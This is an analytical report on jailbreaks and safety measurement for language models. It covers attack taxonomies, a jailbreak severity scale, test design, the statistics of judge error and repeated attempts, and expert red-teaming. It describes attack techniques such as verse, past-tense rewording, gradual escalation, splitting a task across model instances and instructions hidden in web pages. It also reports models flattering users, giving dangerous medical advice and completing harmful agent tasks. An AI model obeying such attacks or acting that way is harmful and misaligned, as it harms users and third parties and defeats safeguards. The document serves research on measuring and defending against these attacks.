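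A safety test can easily miss such errors. AILuminate's judges assess medical, legal and financial advice by whether it includes a disclaimer, not by whether it is true. A false comparison of the same drug under two names could pass if it ended with a suggestion to see a doctor. In the earlier cracked ladder example, calling the ladder completely safe would break the benchmark's rules, but saying it would probably hold and warning the user to be careful might not.

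Bad medical advice can cause severe harm. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit by the parents of a woman with epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. A filter that checks only for forbidden subjects might not have blocked this, because the allegation concerns the advice itself.

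### Agreement with the user

The models in the drug study showed sycophancy, or agreement with a user's false belief. Chen and colleagues use the term only when a model can be shown to have information that contradicts the user's premise. If a model lacks the information that two names refer to the same drug, its agreement is a mistake rather than sycophancy.

A user can prompt this kind of agreement in at least two ways. One is to ask a leading question, which assumes a claim is true, as in "Why does my fern need full sun?" Another is to ask an open question but add an opinion that indicates the expected answer, as in "Does my fern need full sun? I've always thought so." Most ferns do better in shade, and a good answer to either question would mention that.

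A researcher can measure the effect by asking a model the same factual questions with and without a user's opinion. In an invented example, the model answers 80% correctly when the user states no opinion, 92% when the user suggests the right answer and 60% when the user suggests a wrong one. If users are right half the time, the model's overall accuracy is 76%, only slightly below 80%. A researcher who looked only at that average would miss the 32-point gap between users who were right and users who were wrong, even though the users who were wrong needed the model's help more.

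*Helpful, harmless, honest?* and Shapira and colleagues both attribute sycophancy to training on human feedback. According to *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders*, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five commercial assistants on four kinds of task and also concluded that training was the likely cause.

The same paper gives a clinical example in which a patient asks whether they could have caught HIV from a door handle. A model may list unlikely ways this could happen and then offer reassurance. Each sentence might be defensible, but the answer implies that the fear is reasonable, whereas a therapist would try to help the patient find out that it isn't. Refusing to answer wouldn't help either, because the patient needs a clear answer that doesn't feed the fear.

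Sycophancy has been a problem in released products. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering.

### Answers that depend on dialect

Dialect can change a model's answer even when the user isn't trying to influence it. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues gave models short texts in African American English or Standardised American English and asked them to judge the speaker. In some tests, each pair of texts had the same meaning, so the standard version served as a closely matched control.

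The models associated speakers of African American English with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical trial where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, they chose to convict 68.7% of the time when the statement was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in Standardised American English. In a murder case, they chose a death sentence over life imprisonment 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for Standardised American English.

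When the researchers asked about Black people directly, some of the same models gave mostly positive descriptions. Human feedback had apparently trained them to avoid open prejudice without removing the associations with dialect. A test that asked only direct questions would have missed those associations.

These results are now mainly of historical interest as measurements of particular models, the newest of which was GPT-4. Later work suggests the problem extends beyond those models and beyond English. Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, tested seven regional dialects and found bias in every model, in both descriptions and decisions. Unlike in the earlier research, naming the speaker as a dialect user produced more bias than writing in the dialect did. The study extends the original method rather than repeating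 it, so it can't show whether the effect of African American English has changed.

These judgements harm the person being judged, for instance if an employer uses a model to sort job applications. They don't give the user a dangerous new ability. The person being judged may also be unable to detect the harm, because they see only one decision and can't compare it with a decision about the same content in another dialect.

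### Actions by agents

An agent is a model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a payment system. It can cause harm without writing anything forbidden. Suppose the bookshop chatbot can also issue refunds, and a customer says that the manager has already approved one. The chatbot's reply, "Your refund is on its way", is an ordinary sentence. But the refund is harmful if the manager never approved it, and a filter can't detect that from the text.

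*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 110 openly malicious tasks that require several steps with simulated tools. The score measures how much of each task an agent completes, because an agent that agrees to help but can't operate its tools does little damage. With a general-purpose jailbreak template, the average score rose from 48% to 73% for GPT-4o and from 14% to 69% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The template was far from subtle and both models are old, but the results show that a jailbroken agent can still be competent enough to carry out harmful tasks.

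The attacks in *APort Vault*, the payment test described earlier, used more ordinary deception, and only about 19 in every 10,000 succeeded. Even that low rate is more serious for payments than for a chatbot's answers, because a person can ignore an answer, but a payment may be difficult or impossible to reverse. An attacker who can try thousands of times also needs only a few successes.

An agent can also add to a person's abilities by doing work for them. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed, the attackers already knew how to break into networks, but Claude did most of the hands-on work. Checking Claude's answers for unfamiliar information would have missed much of what the attackers gained.

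We can learn less about such actions from existing benchmarks than their category names might suggest. The poems about loss of control were prompts for text on subjects such as software that copies itself. A harmful answer to one of them doesn't show that the model would copy itself if it had the tools. AILuminate's main safety test covers single replies from chatbots, and MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists a standard for agents as a separate project still in development.

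## How are these attacks classified?

Researchers classify these attacks by the type of harm in the output, such as fraud or self-harm. Because a poem, a false job title or a long conversation could each lead to the same harmful output, they also sort attacks by the technique visible in the text, the weakness it exploits, the access an attacker needs, the attacker's aim or the severity of the result. A developer collecting examples for safety training needs to know the technique, while an official deciding whether to restrict a model needs to know the severity.

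### Three security schemes

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's current taxonomy of attacks on AI, lists four goals for attacks on generative models. An attacker may try to make a system unavailable, make it work against its purpose, obtain private information or get around restrictions on its output. Jailbreaks belong to the last group, which NIST calls misuse enablement. A jailbreak requires only query access, the ability to send prompts. Retraining a model to stop it refusing requires control of the model, and NIST gives that attack a separate name.

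The taxonomy divides prompt injection by who carries it out. Direct injection comes from the user, so it can include jailbreaks, while indirect injection comes from a third party who hides instructions in something the model reads. The names vary even within the document. One category is called "direct prompting attacks" in the main text but "prompt injection" in the index, under the same number.

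OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, ranks the risks that developers of AI applications should worry about. Prompt injection ranks first in the latest edition, published in August (OWASP, 2026), as it did in 2023 and 2025. There are relatively few recorded incidents, however, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The ranking reflects practitioners' judgement of the danger, so it is a poor guide to how often attacks happen.

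OWASP has a second list for agents. According to the software vendor Respan, a risk moves to that list once the model can use tools, remember earlier sessions and trigger further events. The bookshop chatbot would move to the second list once it could issue refunds. Many real incidents fall near the boundary between the two lists, and OWASP advises developers to read both.

ATLAS, the catalogue of attack methods maintained by the US research organisation MITRE, follows the steps of an intrusion. It has separate entries for preparing a prompt (*LLM Prompt Crafting*), getting it into the model (*LLM Prompt Injection*) and jailbreaking the model. A single message can match all three. PromptRiskDB, a site that republishes ATLAS data, lists the jailbreak entry under two purposes. It counts as evading a defence when the attacker wants forbidden text, and as gaining privileges when the attacker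 wants the model to use its tools.

| | NIST | OWASP | MITRE ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main basis for sorting | The attacker's goal and access | Risks to an application, in order of importance | The steps of an attack and their purposes |
| A user's jailbreak | A direct prompting attack that enables misuse | A form of prompt injection (2025 edition) | A technique of its own |
| Instructions hidden in a web page | Indirect prompt injection | Prompt injection | Prompt injection, indirect type |
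| Retraining a model to stop it refusing | Fine-tuning circumvention | | Part of the jailbreak entry |

### Sorting by technique

Vassilev and colleagues classify manually written prompts by the two failures of safety training that Wei and colleagues proposed, competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, and list four techniques under each. The techniques under competing objectives are asking for an agreeable opening, discouraging refusals, dictating the style of the answer and role-play. Those under mismatched generalisation are encodings, altered characters, altered words (including synonyms) and changes to the whole prompt, such as translation into a less common language.

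This arrangement depends on a theory of why each technique works. A reader can see that a prompt gives the model a role, but showing that the role creates a conflict between goals takes an experiment. Chowdhury and colleagues found that role-play also weakened the model's internal signal of harm, which suggests that one technique can exploit more than one weakness.

MITRE avoids this problem by listing nine common strategies without assigning them to weaknesses. Some, such as role-play, closely match NIST's techniques. NIST's list does not include others, such as asking for an analysis or template that would have to contain the forbidden material.

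The two organisations also treat Crescendo differently. NIST groups this gradual escalation with automated attacks, in which one model writes prompts to use against another, even though people first carried it out by hand. MITRE mentions Crescendo twice, once under escalation as a strategy and once among the methods that automate such strategies. Someone counting automated attacks would get different totals depending on which page they used.

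Vassilev and colleagues report no test of whether people working independently would sort the same prompts the same way. Disagreement seems likely where categories overlap. For example, if a user asks a model to narrate a burglary as a retired thief in a novel, one person might label the prompt fiction and another role-play, and both labels would be correct.

The subtlest cues fit these lists worst. A milder first request counts as escalation, and the past tense could count as altered wording. But neither NIST's eight techniques nor MITRE's nine strategies include a close match for praise for the model, a favour or a claim of kinship. MITRE says its list is incomplete, but a security team that used either list as a checklist could easily leave out several of the cues that Meincke and colleagues tested.

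### Rating severity

OWASP ranks whole classes of risk, so its list doesn't measure how serious a particular jailbreak is. That was the central question in the June 2026 dispute over Claude Fable 5. On 30 June, Anthropic outlined a way to assess a jailbreak's severity, and a few days later it published a fuller draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) framework. Its partners in the work include Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other members of Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models for cyber defence. The company says government feedback also helped.

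The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. The level depends on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. The top score of 4 means that the output matches expert work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. Output that is often wrong scores lower, because the attacker still needs the expertise to pick out what works.
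- **Breadth:** how many targets, tasks or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted finder keeps confidential, gets zero.

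The table applies the criteria to two invented cases. In the first, a slight rewording gets a model to point out one kind of programming mistake that free scanners already detect. In the second, a publicly posted prompt removes a model's restrictions on a wide range of serious attacks.

| Criterion | Narrow bypass | Universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero | High |
| Breadth | Low | High |
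| Ease of weaponisation | High | High |
| Discoverability | High | High |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

The narrow bypass gets CJS-0 despite being easy to find and use, because scoring stops when the capability gain is zero. The second case resembles one of Anthropic's own examples, a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. Anthropic rated it CJS-4, according to *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026). If the finder had instead reported the prompt in confidence, its discoverability score would have been zero and its total lower. A leak could therefore raise a jailbreak's rating after it is first scored.

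Narrow jailbreaks that do give an attacker something new fall between these extremes. Anthropic expects most of them to be of low to moderate severity because their narrowness limits what an attacker can do.

When the capability gain is above zero, the total is

S = G + B + E + D

where the letters stand for the four criteria in the order above. Adding scores may seem odd on a scale whose levels multiply, but the two are compatible. If each point represents the same multiple k of risk, then

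k^S = k^G × k^B × k^E × k^D

so adding the scores amounts to multiplying the risks. This also explains why zero capability gain needs its own rule. A jailbreak that adds nothing should have no risk however widely people share it, but in a sum, a zero on one criterion leaves the other scores standing.

Adding the scores gives every criterion equal weight, which is harder to defend. Suppose one jailbreak scores 4 for capability gain and 1 on each of the other three criteria, while another scores 1 for capability gain and 2 on each of the others. Both total 7 and start at the same level, although the first could help an expert do severe damage and the second offers only slight help that is easier to get.

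Assessors may use their judgement to raise the level above the calculated one, but never to lower it. They may raise it, for instance, if a jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak becomes more dangerous in combination with other known weaknesses. This rule is a sensible precaution against a company downplaying its own problems, but it also prevents assessors from correcting a score that is too high.

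### What counts as a gain?

Capability gain is the most important criterion and probably the hardest to score, because it depends on what else is available. Anthropic uses the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw at that time would have been severe, because Anthropic assumes no other tool could find it then. The same jailbreak, producing identical model behaviour, would now get CJS-0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell.

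Anthropic's own tests suggest a capability gain of zero for the outputs in Amazon's report on Fable 5. However, assessors could rate either the outputs a tester demonstrated or everything the technique might unlock, and officials were worried about the latter. The two sides could therefore have agreed fully on the framework and still given different scores.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, an article in a security newsletter, calls the four criteria a solid foundation but objects that they leave out where the model is running. A jailbreak would get the same rating whether it worked on a customer service chatbot or on an agent that controls a company's servers. The article draws on experience with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and which Anthropic cites as a precedent. CVSS scores became the main basis for deciding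 which flaws to repair first, even though they don't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced repair rules based on CVSS with a method that includes more context.

A developer can't know every setting in which customers will use its model, so a general rating has to leave some context out. Customers could add it themselves, but Resilient Cyber expects most won't, as happened with CVSS.

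The article also questions whether AI companies should maintain the scale that rates their own products. This matters most for capability gain, because the more tools an assessor includes in the comparison, the smaller the gain looks. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic chose the comparison models and ran the tests. The article favors housing a shared standard in OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System, a broader project then at version 0.8. Its writer admits to bias as a founding member of that project, whose other founding members include representatives of Anthropic.

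*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes that government agencies assess jailbreaks. The agencies would reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on models from across the industry, which would make the comparison independent of the developer. The proposed criteria are universality, the danger of what the jailbreak unlocks, how many people can obtain or reproduce it, and depth, meaning whether it works for a single message, a whole conversation or a long task by an agent. Anthropic has no separate criterion for depth, although the espionage campaign it disclosed in 2025 did its damage through long agentic work.

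0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a third score, from 0 to 10, that helps a bounty programme rank the jailbreaks researchers submit. It counts how many models and companies a technique affects. Anthropic's breadth criterion counts tasks and targets instead, so a technique that worked on every company's model might score no higher than one that worked only on Claude.

### A poem on every axis

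Suppose a user asks the bookshop chatbot in rhyme who poured the wine, and the chatbot names the murderer despite its instructions. The table classifies this harmless attack by each feature.

| Feature | Classification |
|---|---|
| Technique | Verse, with synonyms for words that might trigger a refusal |
| Closest entry in NIST's list | Altered words |
| Closest entry in MITRE's list | Obfuscation and transformation |
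| Weakness | Probably mismatched generalisation |
| Attacker and access | The user, with query access only |
| Knowledge | None of the model's internals (a "black-box" attack) |
| Aim | Misuse enablement |
| OWASP risk | Prompt injection |
| Hazard category | None of AILuminate's 12 |
| Severity | Outside the CJS scale, which covers only cyberattacks |

NIST's term "style injection" refers to the style of the chatbot's answer, not the prompt. A prompt written as a poem would qualify only if the user also asked the chatbot to reply in verse.

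The attack's aim depends on where the chatbot got the ending. If the model learned it in training, the user has only bypassed a restriction. If the bookshop had pasted the endings of unpublished novels into the system prompt, the same poem would also be an attack on private information.

We can't tell from the poem how general the attack is. It might be universal or transferable, Vassilev and colleagues' term for an attack that also works on other models. Finding out would require testing it with other novels and other chatbots. Either way, by analogy with the CJS scale, the severity would be zero for a published novel, since anyone can read the last page.

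### Where the categories break down

Real prompts often combine techniques. The folk-tale attack by Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues used an unusual style, a fictional setting and a request for scholarly analysis, which covers at least two of MITRE's strategies. Giving such a prompt a single label can attribute the combined effect of several techniques to just one. Suppose the bookshop chatbot reveals an ending 20% of the time when users ask plainly, 25% when they ask in verse, 25% when they mention an essay and 60% when they do both. A researcher who labelled the combined prompt "verse" would report a gain of 40 percentage points for a technique that adds 5 on its own. Recording every technique in a prompt would avoid the wrong label, but researchers would still need to test the parts separately to learn how they interact.

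Other attacks don't fit any entry neatly. The spies who used Claude Code split their operation into innocent-looking tasks and gave them to separate instances of the model. NIST's list includes splitting, but only of sensitive words into fragments, and MITRE's escalation entry describes a series of prompts that gradually moves from acceptable requests to harmful ones. Neither covers dividing a plan so that no single instance is given all of it.

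Sometimes a prompt's text doesn't contain the information needed to classify it. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign, by how much they help attackers compared with defenders. It places authorised break-in tests in the second most dangerous group and says that legitimate work differs from harmful work in who does it and with whose permission. A request to "fix this code" can fall into two groups at once. Repairing simple or already identified flaws counts as benign, while finding flaws that other models can find counts as low-risk but potentially harmful, and a model asked to fix unfamiliar code has to do both.

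Cues that bias ordinary answers have no clear place in these classifications. In the cracked ladder example, the user's mention of a promise may make the answer dangerously lenient, but there is no attacker and no restriction to get around. NIST's taxonomy explicitly excludes failures that happen without an adversary, such as inaccuracy, and MITRE's entries all begin with an adversary. Trend Micro's summary of OWASP's 2025 list defines prompt injection as user input that unintentionally alters a model's behaviour or output. That definition would include the ladder example, but it is so broad that it would also cover a typing error.

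The classification changes if someone other than the user supplies the cue. Suppose a ladder seller hides a line in a product page telling AI models to describe small cracks as harmless, and a chatbot reads the page and gives the same lenient answer. NIST would call this an indirect prompt injection that violates the system's integrity. Only the seller's version would count as a security incident, even though the user's risk of falling is the same in both cases.

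## How are these attacks tested, and how far can the numbers be trusted?

Small choices in test design can change the result by tens of percentage points. Changing only the judge model lowered the past-tense attack's success rate on GPT-4o from 88% to 65%. The choice of requests, the number of attempts and the active filters matter just as much.

### A test, step by step

In the bookshop example, a researcher might want to know whether the chatbot gives away endings more often when the user says the chatbot has already told the rest of a reading group the answer.

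The researcher first chooses requests about several novels, because the chatbot may refuse to reveal the ending of a new thriller more often than that of a classic. The model also has to know the endings, or its ignorance will look like refusal. It is best to fix the list before trying the cue, because keeping only the novels on which it worked would overstate its effect. Published lists of requests make results easier to compare, but developers may have trained their models on them. For this reason, the testing company Gray Swan uses private test items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of results on its own safety tests.

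Each novel then needs two prompts, one with the cue and one with a matched control, such as the remark that the group met at the library. Jailbreak benchmarks often compare against the plain request instead, which is enough for a developer who only wants to know how much protection a rewrite removes. Results also vary with the exact wording, so MLCommons (2026) recommends using several variants of each attack, with written rules for choosing them.

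The researcher sends each prompt many times, each time in a new conversation with the same model version, system prompt and settings. Alternating between the two versions of the prompt helps in case the company updates the model or its filters partway through.

A judge then labels every reply, ideally without knowing which version of the prompt produced it. Goel and colleagues, who built the AILuminate jailbreak test, gave their judge the reply and the original request, not the reworded one. Finally, researchers subtract the control's rate from the cue's rate and calculate a margin of error.

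### Why the number of requests matters

In the first section, the chatbot revealed the ending in 60 of 200 conversations with the control and 90 of 200 with the cue. Suppose those conversations covered eight novels, with 25 conversations per novel for each version.

| Novel | Revealed with control | Revealed with cue | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 0 |
| B | 2 of 25 | 4 of 25 | 8 |
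| C | 5 of 25 | 17 of 25 | 48 |
| D | 10 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 4 |
| E | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 | 40 |
| F | 15 of 25 | 14 of 25 | −4 |
| G | 1 of 25 | 6 of 25 | 20 |
| H | 24 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 4 |
| All | 60 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 15 |

The average difference is still 15 points, but most of it comes from novels C and E. A different set of eight novels might have included neither.

The first section gave a margin of about 9 points either way. That is right if every conversation concerns the same novel and the researcher cares only about that one. To estimate the effect on novels in general, the researcher should treat each novel's difference as a single observation:

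margin = t × s / √n

Here n is the number of novels (8), s is the standard deviation of their differences (19.3 points), and t is a multiplier for 95% confidence that depends on n (2.36 for eight novels). The margin is about 16 points, so the effect could be from −1 to 31 points. Because that range includes zero, the same 400 conversations no longer show clearly that the cue works.

Ten times as many conversations about these eight novels would cut the 9-point margin to 3, but the 16-point margin only to about 14. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from differences between novels, and only more novels can reduce it. The same applies to the 2026 persuasion study, whose 126,000 conversations covered only six substances. More complicated tests need a statistical model that separates variation between requests from variation between replies to the same request. The UK AI Security Institute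 has released HiBayES, a framework for data with this layered structure.

### How judge errors distort a rate

Suppose a model gives harmful replies 2% of the time, and the judge flags 90% of harmful replies and 5% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 replies, 20 are harmful, and the judge flags 18 of them. It also flags 49 of the 980 safe replies. The reported rate is 67 in 1,000, or 6.7%, which is more than three times the true rate. Nearly three quarters of the flagged replies are safe.

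In general, if p is the true rate, s is the share of harmful replies that the judge catches and f is the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags, the reported rate q is

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

A researcher who has checked the judge against human labels can reverse this:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

With the numbers above, (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05) recovers the true rate of 2%. But when harmful replies are rare, a small error in the judge's assumed false-positive rate can change the result a lot. If the judge flags 6% of safe replies instead of 5%, the same 6.7% implies a true rate of only 0.8%.

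Comparisons between a cue and its control are more reliable. If the judge has the same error rates on both, the false alarms cancel and the reported difference is s − f times the true difference. In this example, a true effect of 10 points would be reported as 8.5 points.

The errors may not be the same, however, because attacks change what replies look like. A story, a poem or a mock interview can confuse a judge that does well on ordinary answers. The AILuminate jailbreak test shows how much this could matter. Goel and colleagues checked five candidate judges on a set of 921 labelled items, which they rewrote using every attack in the test. The one they chose missed 17.1% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe ones. (Another candidate wrongly flagged only 1.3%, but it missed 84.8% of the harmful replies.)

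A judge with those error rates would flag at least 29.7% of replies, even if all of them were safe. It flagged only 20.1% of the replies to the original requests, so it must have raised fewer false alarms on those replies than on the check set. If it raised more false alarms on replies to the attacks, the attacks could look more effective than they were. For example, if the judge wrongly flagged 5% of safe replies to the original requests and 29.7% of safe replies to the attacks, and missed 17.1% of harmful replies in both cases, the true rate of harmful replies would be about 19% both with and without the attacks. The whole reported rise from 20.1% to 39.9% would then be due to the judge's errors.

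This is an extreme case, and it works out neatly because the 5% is invented. The check set may also have been harder to judge than typical replies to the attacks, in which case 29.7% is too high for both. But the published error rates can't rule out that judge error explains a good part of the rise. MLCommons describes them as not yet suitable for high-stakes decisions, and in its 2026 update it recommends checking a judge separately on each family of attacks, because an overall error rate can hide kinds of attack that the judge consistently gets wrong.

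### Is the answer any use?

A yes-or-no label treats a vague reply and a complete set of instructions alike. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) developed a graded alternative in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. A judge model decides whether the reply refused, then rates how convincing and how specific it was, each from 1 to 5. A refusal scores zero. Any other reply scores

(convincing + specific − 2) / 8

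which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the bookshop chatbot replies that someone the victim trusted did it, out of jealousy. A judge might rate this 5 for convincing and 2 for specific, which gives a score of 0.63. A yes-or-no judge would have to call it either a full success or a complete failure.

With this scoring, Souly and colleagues found that earlier methods had greatly overstated how well many jailbreaks worked. Some attacks got past the refusal but produced replies too vague or confused to help anyone.

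An average of graded scores can still mislead. An average of 0.5 could come from replies that are all half useful, or from complete answers to half of the requests and refusals of the rest. An attacker would usually prefer the second. The scale also doesn't measure accuracy, so a wrong reply can score well if it is specific and convincing.

Checking the accuracy of dangerous instructions is difficult and risky. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem in *The Jailbreak Tax* by making models refuse harmless subjects, such as mathematics, and then jailbreaking them. Mathematical answers are easy to mark. They defined the tax as the share of its accuracy that a model loses:

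tax = (normal accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) / normal accuracy

The jailbreak tax is the share of a model's accuracy that is lost after a jailbreak. If a model normally gets 90% of problems right and gets 63% right after a jailbreak, the tax is 30%. In one study, every attack tested got models to answer mathematics questions they had been set up to refuse, but accuracy fell by as much as 92%.

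Jailbreaks don't always make a model less accurate, though. AISI, the UK institute, reports that its experts' universal jailbreaks reliably extract forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. An attack that forces the model into a strange format or a long pretence may make it worse at the task, while a good attack leaves the task nearly unchanged. We can infer that subtle cues should reduce accuracy very little, since by definition they barely change the request. But a cue can still make an answer less useful by changing the question, as some past-tense rewordings did.

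### What repeated attempts do

An attacker can try again after a refusal. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is about 87%. The table adds two recent measurements by Gray Swan of how often an attack gets help with chemical weapons in a single attempt. The figures for 10 and 100 attempts are calculated, not measured, and assume that attempts are independent.

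| Model | One attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 1.4% | 13% | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (November 2026) | 5.7% | 44% | 99.7% |

On one attempt, the attack is four times as likely to succeed against Gemini 4 Neon as against GPT-6.2 Astra. After 100 attempts, it would probably have succeeded at least once against each model. A low success rate per attempt is reassuring only if something limits how many times an attacker can try.

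Real attempts are not independent. A 2% average success rate could mean that every request has a 2% chance, or that 2% of requests always succeed and the others never do. In the second case, 100 attempts at a randomly chosen request would be no more likely to produce a success than one attempt. The past-tense results on GPT-4o fall between these two cases. A single rewording succeeded 57% of the time, so if attempts were independent, at least one of 20 rewordings would have succeeded on nearly every request. The actual figure was 88%, which suggests that about one request in eight was much harder to get a harmful answer to than the rest.

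If 100 independent attempts all fail, an attack's true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, because an attack with that rate fails 100 times in a row about 5% of the time. For larger tests, this upper limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of attempts, so ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 attempts without a success.

### From HarmBench to AILuminate

By 2024, researchers had many safety tests but no common one. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which developers had used to evaluate the leading models.

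Two benchmarks tried to make jailbreak studies comparable. HarmBench (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences, using 510 harmful behaviours. It found that the maximum length of the model's reply, which earlier papers had not standardised, strongly affected the measured success rate. JailbreakBench (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) paired 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on similar subjects and kept a public store of attack prompts so that other teams could rerun them.

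Researchers still borrow requests from both, but the original results come from models that are now old, and developers have had more than two years to train on the prompts. Cisco (2026), a network equipment maker that also tests models, adds that HarmBench and AILuminate are designed to test only single-turn attacks and so understate the risk from an attacker who keeps adapting.

The main industry test of these attacks is the AILuminate jailbreak benchmark. Goel and colleagues sent each model the same 1,200 harmful requests, first unchanged and then rewritten with every attack in their collection. The share of safe answers fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points, a drop they call the resilience gap.

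The benchmark also grades each model by comparing its rate of harmful answers with a reference model's. According to MLCommons' results page, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, every model gave more harmful answers under attack. Thirty-five of the 39 dropped at least one grade, six of them dropped two, and none scored above "Good". A "Good" model can still give harmful answers up to 23% of the time.

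The 19.8-point gap is an average over attacks of very different strength. The weakest had almost no effect overall, while the two strongest lowered safety a great deal. Effects also varied by model. Nearly every attack lowered at least one model's share of safe answers by more than 30 points, and nearly every attack made at least one model safer. Adding weak attacks to the collection would shrink the gap without making any model harder to break. An attacker who knows which attack works on a given model can expect a much higher success rate than the average suggests. Goel and colleagues say the grades don't measure risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

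The 39 models are anonymous and were the easiest to run from a list of the top 100 open-weight models, so the results can't help anyone choose between products. MLCommons planned a full version for early 2026, but its February update provided a testing method and no new scores. In June 2026, its overview still gave the results for the same 39 models.

In *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026) argue that well-known styles of attack tend to be overrepresented in test collections, so a model can score well by resisting the familiar ones. They sort attacks by how they manipulate the model, assign each prompt to only one category, and sample across the categories. This should make later results easier to compare. The method covers rewordings that preserve a request's meaning, but it excludes multi-turn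 attacks and those that depend mainly on social engineering, which leaves out much of what makes a cue persuasive. A model could therefore do well on such a benchmark and still produce harmful outputs when a user flatters it or leads it there gradually over a conversation.

A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a benchmark that counts only harmful answers. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index in December that combines refusal of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones. It draws on four public tests and one new test of common jailbreak techniques. A combined score is convenient for choosing a model, but two models can get the same score even if one refuses too much and the other too little.

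### Expert red-teaming in the UK

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses before someone else does. Unlike a benchmark, which runs a fixed set of attacks, a red team keeps changing its approach until something works. AISI's red team measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. This measure is useful because, by December 2025, they had found one in every system they tested.

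The table gives the details behind the 40-fold rise in search time for biological misuse.

| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Expert time | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Attack | Publicly known weakness | New and complex |
| Success rate | 98% | 89% |

The success rates alone would suggest only a slight improvement. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts.

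The figures come from two unnamed models and one well-defended subject, so they don't show a general trend across the industry. In another comparison, the team needed about 20 minutes to break an open-weight model and five hours to break a well-defended closed one. In data from a public attack competition covering models from six companies, a model's general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how often attacks succeeded.

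Expert hours are also a rough unit. They depend on the team's skill, luck and the software it has built from earlier tests. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Star, describes the team using an algorithm to send one system thousands of automated prompts until its safeguards failed. An expert can make far more attempts in an hour with such a tool than by typing prompts by hand.

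The newest results come from the institute's 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The technology news site The Decoder reports that the institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

Safeguards may have improved considerably even though the cyberattack jailbreak took six hours, close to the seven that the biological jailbreak took in 2025. The subjects differ, and the team had once needed only about 10 minutes for a request outside biology.

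For GPT-5.6, the team found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's summary of OpenAI's safety document. The jailbroken model seemed to do as well as usual on public hacking tests, so there was little sign of a jailbreak tax. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific attacks before release, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

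Automated search may make expert hours a less informative measure of how hard a system is to break. In February 2026, the UK institute announced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can do the same, the computing an attack needs and the number of attempts a company allows will matter more than an expert's time.

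### Why rates from different papers can't be ranked

Some of the best-known figures look as though they belong on one scale.

| Test | Success rate | Requests | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo on GPT-4 | 98% | 50 | Requests on which at least one of 10 runs succeeded |
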